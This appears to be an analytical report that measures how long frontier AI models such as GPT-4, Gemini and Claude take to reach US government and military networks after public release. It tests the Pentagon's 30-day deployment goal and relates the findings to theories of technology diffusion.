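A lag can be negative. Google's cloud received its IL5 authorization 372 days before Google offered the first Gemini model to developers in December 2023, so Gemini's lag is −372 days.

### OpenAI's models

OpenAI has the longest public record, mostly because Microsoft announces approvals for its cloud. Lags in the table run from a model's public release unless otherwise noted.

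| Model or product | Start | Endpoint | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | FedRAMP High on commercial Azure, 1 Aug 2023 | 140 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Test version on Top Secret cloud, 2 May 2024 | 415 |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | FedRAMP High on Azure Government, 12 Aug 2024 | 517 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | FedRAMP High on Azure Government, 12 Aug 2024 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | IL4 and IL5, 3 Sept 2024 | 113 |
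| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Top Secret accreditation, 16 Jan 2025 | 248 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | Available on Secret and Top Secret clouds, 15 Jan 2026 | 35 |
| ChatGPT | Award, 16 June 2025 | Maven, between 17 Apr and 10 July 2026 | 305 to 389 |
| ChatGPT | Award, 16 June 2025 | GenAI.mil, 31 Aug 2026 | 441 |
| ChatGPT | Announcement, 9 Feb 2026 | GenAI.mil, 31 Aug 2026 | 203 |

The claim that the government once took 17 months to clear a frontier model comes from GPT-4's lag of 517 days. That figure is correct only for Azure Government, and it rests on the assumption that the approval Microsoft announced in August 2024 covered GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) announced that its OpenAI service, including GPT-4, had FedRAMP High on its commercial cloud after 140 days, so a civilian agency could have used the model there a year earlier. Offices with controlled military data could not, because that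 data required IL4 or higher, so the longer lag is more accurate for them.

The measured lags for GPT-4 and GPT-4o both end on 12 August 2024, when Microsoft got approval for a single service that provided both models. The 426-day difference between the lags is exactly the time between the two models' releases, and nobody had worked faster on GPT-4o. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o on 11 August, its lag would have been one day. The blog post *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever* compares GPT-4's 17 months with GPT-4o's three and wrongly concludes that the lag has collapsed.

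The drop from 248 days for GPT-4o to 35 for GPT-5.2 is more meaningful because the two lags end on different dates. But they also end at different events, accreditation for GPT-4o and availability for GPT-5.2. The Top Secret cloud's OpenAI service was already accredited by the time GPT-5.2 came out, so Microsoft was adding a model to an approved service. The 35 days may also be faster than Microsoft's normal pace. According to its announcement, government customers asked for faster access, and their requests influenced "an accelerated release timeline".

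### Gemini and Claude

Gemini has the shortest lag to a department-wide rollout, at 21 or 175 days from release, depending on whether GenAI.mil opened with Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shared-endpoint effect appears again for accreditation. Google's generative AI service reached FedRAMP High on 20 March 2025, 463 days after the release of Gemini 1.0 Pro and 301 days after that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the blog post's release dates.

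Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on Amazon's cloud 337 days after its release. The older Claude 3 Haiku, approved the same day, took 445 days from the announcement of the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024, or 436 days from 13 March, when Anthropic first offered Haiku. The nine-day difference is small in a lag of over a year, but it would be almost a third of a 30-day goal.

Claude's lag to mission use has a much wider range, which depends only on the standard of proof. Anthropic first offered Claude to customers on 14 March 2023. If the appeals judges were right that the department began using it in connection with operations in 2024, the lag was between 293 and 658 days. Measured to the Venezuela raid of January 2026, which journalists linked to Claude, it was 1,026 days. Measured to March 2026, when the head of the CDAO confirmed on the record that the military was using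 Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, it was 1,099 days.

The companies' ranking therefore depends on the endpoint. Google was the first to reach department-wide rollout, which Anthropic never reached. But Anthropic has the earliest public evidence of mission use among the four companies. Michael named ChatGPT and Grok, but not Gemini, when he described what Maven's users had been trying in September.

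### Testing the 30-day goal

The memo of 9 January 2026 calls for the latest models to be "deployed" within 30 days of public release but does not define which event counts as deployment. A few models have good enough dates to test the 30-day target under at least one meaning of the word.

| Model | Endpoint | Lag in days | Within 30 days? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GenAI.mil | 21 | Yes | The Pentagon has not confirmed the version, and the launch came before the memo |
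| GPT-5.2 | Secret and Top Secret clouds | 35 | No, by five days | The memo came on day 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | IL5 on Amazon's cloud | More than 59 | No | Another supplier's cloud may have been faster |
| GPT-5.6 | Azure Government | At least 36 | No | The release date is inferred |
| ChatGPT Mil's model | GenAI.mil | Unknown | Unknown | The Pentagon has not named the version |

GPT-5.2 is a poor test of the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, so the model was 29 days old when Hegseth signed the memo, and its 30-day deadline passed the next day. The 35-day lag is better read as a baseline for what one supplier could do on classified clouds before it had a deadline. Compared with that baseline, Hegseth asked for delivery only five days faster, at least from suppliers already inside an accredited cloud.

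The later models are fairer tests, but their release dates must be partly inferred. AWS announced IL5 approval of GPT-5.4 on 25 June 2026, more than 59 days after the model's release, since civilian agencies could buy the newer GPT-5.5 from 27 April. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that GPT-5.6 was available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced the same models for Azure Government on 9 September. The lag was therefore at least 36 days, unless OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 to the government before selling it to the public.

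ChatGPT Mil could have met the goal only with a model released on or after 1 August.

These results do not show that the policy has failed. A model that reached Azure Government in September might have run on a classified network in August without any announcement. The CDAO may also count from a date in its agreements with the companies. But in the public evidence, only one model may have met the goal, and that was before the goal was set.

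A proper score would also need to count models that are never deployed. Suppose a company releases ten models in a year and the department deploys only one, 20 days after its release. Officials could accurately report either that every deployed model met the deadline or that nine of the ten releases missed it.

### The age of the newest model in use

A lag describes a single delivery and never changes afterward. A second measure, the age of the newest model in use, shows what staff are working with on a given day. If R(t) is the release date of the newest model in use on day t, its age is

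A(t) = t − R(t)

The age of the model staff use rises by one day every day and drops when a newer model arrives. If each model reaches staff L days after its release, and a new one comes out every G days, the age climbs from L to L + G before each replacement and averages L + G/2. With a lag of 30 days and a new release every 120, staff would work with a model between 30 and 150 days old, averaging 90.

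That matters for the 30-day goal because Hegseth's complaint in the Department of War memo is about the age of the models. The department could meet his deadline every time and still spend most of the year on models that are months old. Civilians would too, since their newest model would be 60 days old on average in the same example. The military's own delay adds only 30 days to that average.

In Microsoft's classified clouds, a model's lag can differ greatly from the age of the newest model available. On 15 January 2026 the newest OpenAI model there, GPT-5.2, was 35 days old. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a summary for Microsoft's customers updated on 9 August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition. If nothing newer had arrived, GPT-5.2 was by then 241 days old, but its lag was still 35 days. Agencies could already buy GPT-5.6 for less sensitive work. The summary may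 have missed an addition, and other suppliers had models on classified networks, so 241 days is an upper limit on the age of the newest model there.

Some records lack the dates needed for this calculation. Microsoft's list of models in Azure Government, for example, is undated. Its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.1, version 13 November 2025, which would suggest a short lag if the list was current in December 2025 but a serious delay if it was current in August 2026.

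These examples concern availability. Measuring the age of the models people actually use would require logs showing which version answered each prompt. Those logs could also be used to calculate the average model age across prompts. If nine in ten questions on GenAI.mil went to a 200-day-old model that uses less computing power and the rest went to a 30-day-old model, the newest model would be 30 days old, but the average age would be 183 days. With computing power as scarce as officials say, the average may better describe most people's experience.

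A unit may have good reason to keep an older model for a few more months. It may have learned where that model makes mistakes, and Michael told Vincent that the models' strengths differ with the mission.

### Who calls adoption fast, and who calls it slow

Pentagon leaders tend to call past adoption slow and current adoption fast. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report Michael's view that the department has historically deployed too little AI. When ChatGPT and Grok opened on GenAI.mil, an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". That rollout came 441 days after OpenAI's award and about eight weeks after the date that Kelley and Konkel had reported. The phrase would better suit the replacement of Claude in Maven, which happened during a war and took 7 to 19 weeks.

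The other main argument that adoption is fast rests on user counts. Michael's 1.5 million users in six months and the two million in one week that Graham reported both measure how many people opened a tool. The blog post relies on accreditation, which a tool can receive before any soldier has used it. By both endpoints, adoption was faster in 2026 than in 2023.

People who call adoption slow are usually talking about the work itself. One official told Vincent that the department should "not oversell" its progress. The official estimated that 20 minutes of work at home, with a paid Claude account, took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send questions to a model, and it could not work inside the official's email. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although users had built more than 100,000 on the platform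 by then. The complaint probably concerned agents that act in other systems, which need such connections. The time comparison is one person's estimate about one kind of work, but no count of users would show the difference, because the official had access to GenAI.mil and would be counted as a user.

Michael and the anonymous official can both be right unless they are using the same endpoint, such as the time a typical task takes on a military network. A trial could settle a disagreement about that endpoint by giving similar staff the same tasks on GenAI.mil and on the commercial version of the same model, then comparing times and errors.

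A third group thinks adoption is too fast. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper testing takes longer than the Pentagon allowed for its 2025 prototypes, an objection that doesn't depend on disputing any of the dates. Hegseth openly accepts the tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because he considers a 30-day lag a success and she might consider it a warning.

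### Theories of how technologies spread

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers describes how a person learns of an innovation, forms a view of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and finally seeks confirmation that the choice was right. Rogers treated the decision and the use as separate stages. On his account a contract is at most a decision, and pilots and rollouts are the beginning of use. He also allowed for discontinuance, when someone drops an innovation after adopting it. Claude's case fits discontinuance better than any of the five endpoints, which record when a system reaches a stage of adoption but not when its use ends.

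Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt, from the first 2.5 percent, whom he called innovators, to the last 16 percent. On that scale, a few hundred officers in a pilot are innovators at most, and GenAI.mil's early reach of more than a third of the department within eight weeks would be remarkable. But his categories describe people who mostly choose for themselves, and he distinguished such choices from decisions that an authority makes for everyone else. Hegseth told the whole department to log in, and one manager told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI, so a rise in users under those conditions reflects obedience more than persuasion.

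Critics of stage models say that organizations skip and repeat stages, and the Pentagon's record supports them. ChatGPT, for example, reached targeting staff before it reached office clerks. The stages are still useful as labels for evidence, as long as nobody uses an early stage to predict when a later one will happen.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked why some armed forces adopt a major innovation and others do not. In his adoption-capacity theory, the answer depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organization must change to use it. The cost is lower when civilians already buy the same technology. An innovation spreads slowly and favors a few rich states if it is expensive and disruptive, and spreads quickly if it is cheap and easy to fit in.

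The theory predicts that access to frontier models should spread fast, since an agency could buy a Grok license for 42 cents and a chatbot changes a clerk's job little, but that changing how a headquarters plans a campaign should take far longer. The evidence from NATO roughly fits this. Maven was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations while the colonel running the project was still trying to win over officers who preferred PowerPoint.

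Urgency may matter as well as capacity. Maven's user count doubled in the eight months that included the campaign against Iran, while the staff's budgets and habits changed less. A defender of Horowitz could answer that Palantir and the commands had spent years building the capacity used in the war. Looking at a command that had Maven but no role in the war could separate the two explanations, but the Pentagon has not published user counts by command.

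*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest general case that AI adoption will be slow. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the building of products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through people and organizations. Companies can invent quickly, but diffusion moves only as fast as institutions change, and they expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against counting users. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, they note, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. For GenAI.mil, a similar measure of working hours would be far more informative than a total of 1.7 million users.

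Maven is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because targeting is about as dangerous as work gets, and by 2026 a frontier model had been part of it for months at least. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a broader version of this objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointing to doctors and other professionals who already used chatbots at work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Claude summarized text inside a system that took most of a decade to build, and that people still made the decisions. Evidence that a command had reorganized its targeting around a language model within a year or so, and had made better decisions as a result, would count clearly against them, but none is public.

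### Matching the endpoint to the question

Compliance with the 30-day goal should be measured from the general release of a named version to its availability on a named network. The score should include every model that a supplier released, even those the department never installed. A supplier's offer to deploy a model should not count as deployment unless the CDAO defines "deployed" that way.

To test whether security reviews slow adoption, researchers should measure the lag from the day a company submits its security documents to the day the official decides on accreditation. Measuring from public release also counts the months before the company applied, a delay the review office cannot shorten.

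A budget official deciding whether to renew a license needs data on repeat use, such as the share of staff who open the tool in a typical week and still do so six months later. A commander deciding whether to rely on a model in operations needs data on mission use, and error rates from a comparison with staff working without the model. For someone worried about safety, the most useful number is the gap between a version's arrival on a network and its first use in a real operation, because that is the time available for testing it there. A short gap may deserve concern, regardless of when the project began.

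Comparing rival militaries is harder. Horowitz's theory suggests looking for mission use across many units that have changed how they work. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, similarly argues from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies change armed forces gradually and through wide use. On that view, a force with year-old models in every headquarters could have an advantage over one with the newest model in a single cell. The public record on China doesn't contain dates for either kind of adoption.

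An analyst whose job is to warn of a rival's progress might still start with an earlier endpoint. A Chinese request for a DeepSeek tool doesn't prove that soldiers used one, but it may be the first sign outsiders get. Waiting for proof of mission use would give fewer false alarms, but the analyst would learn of a real change months or years late.
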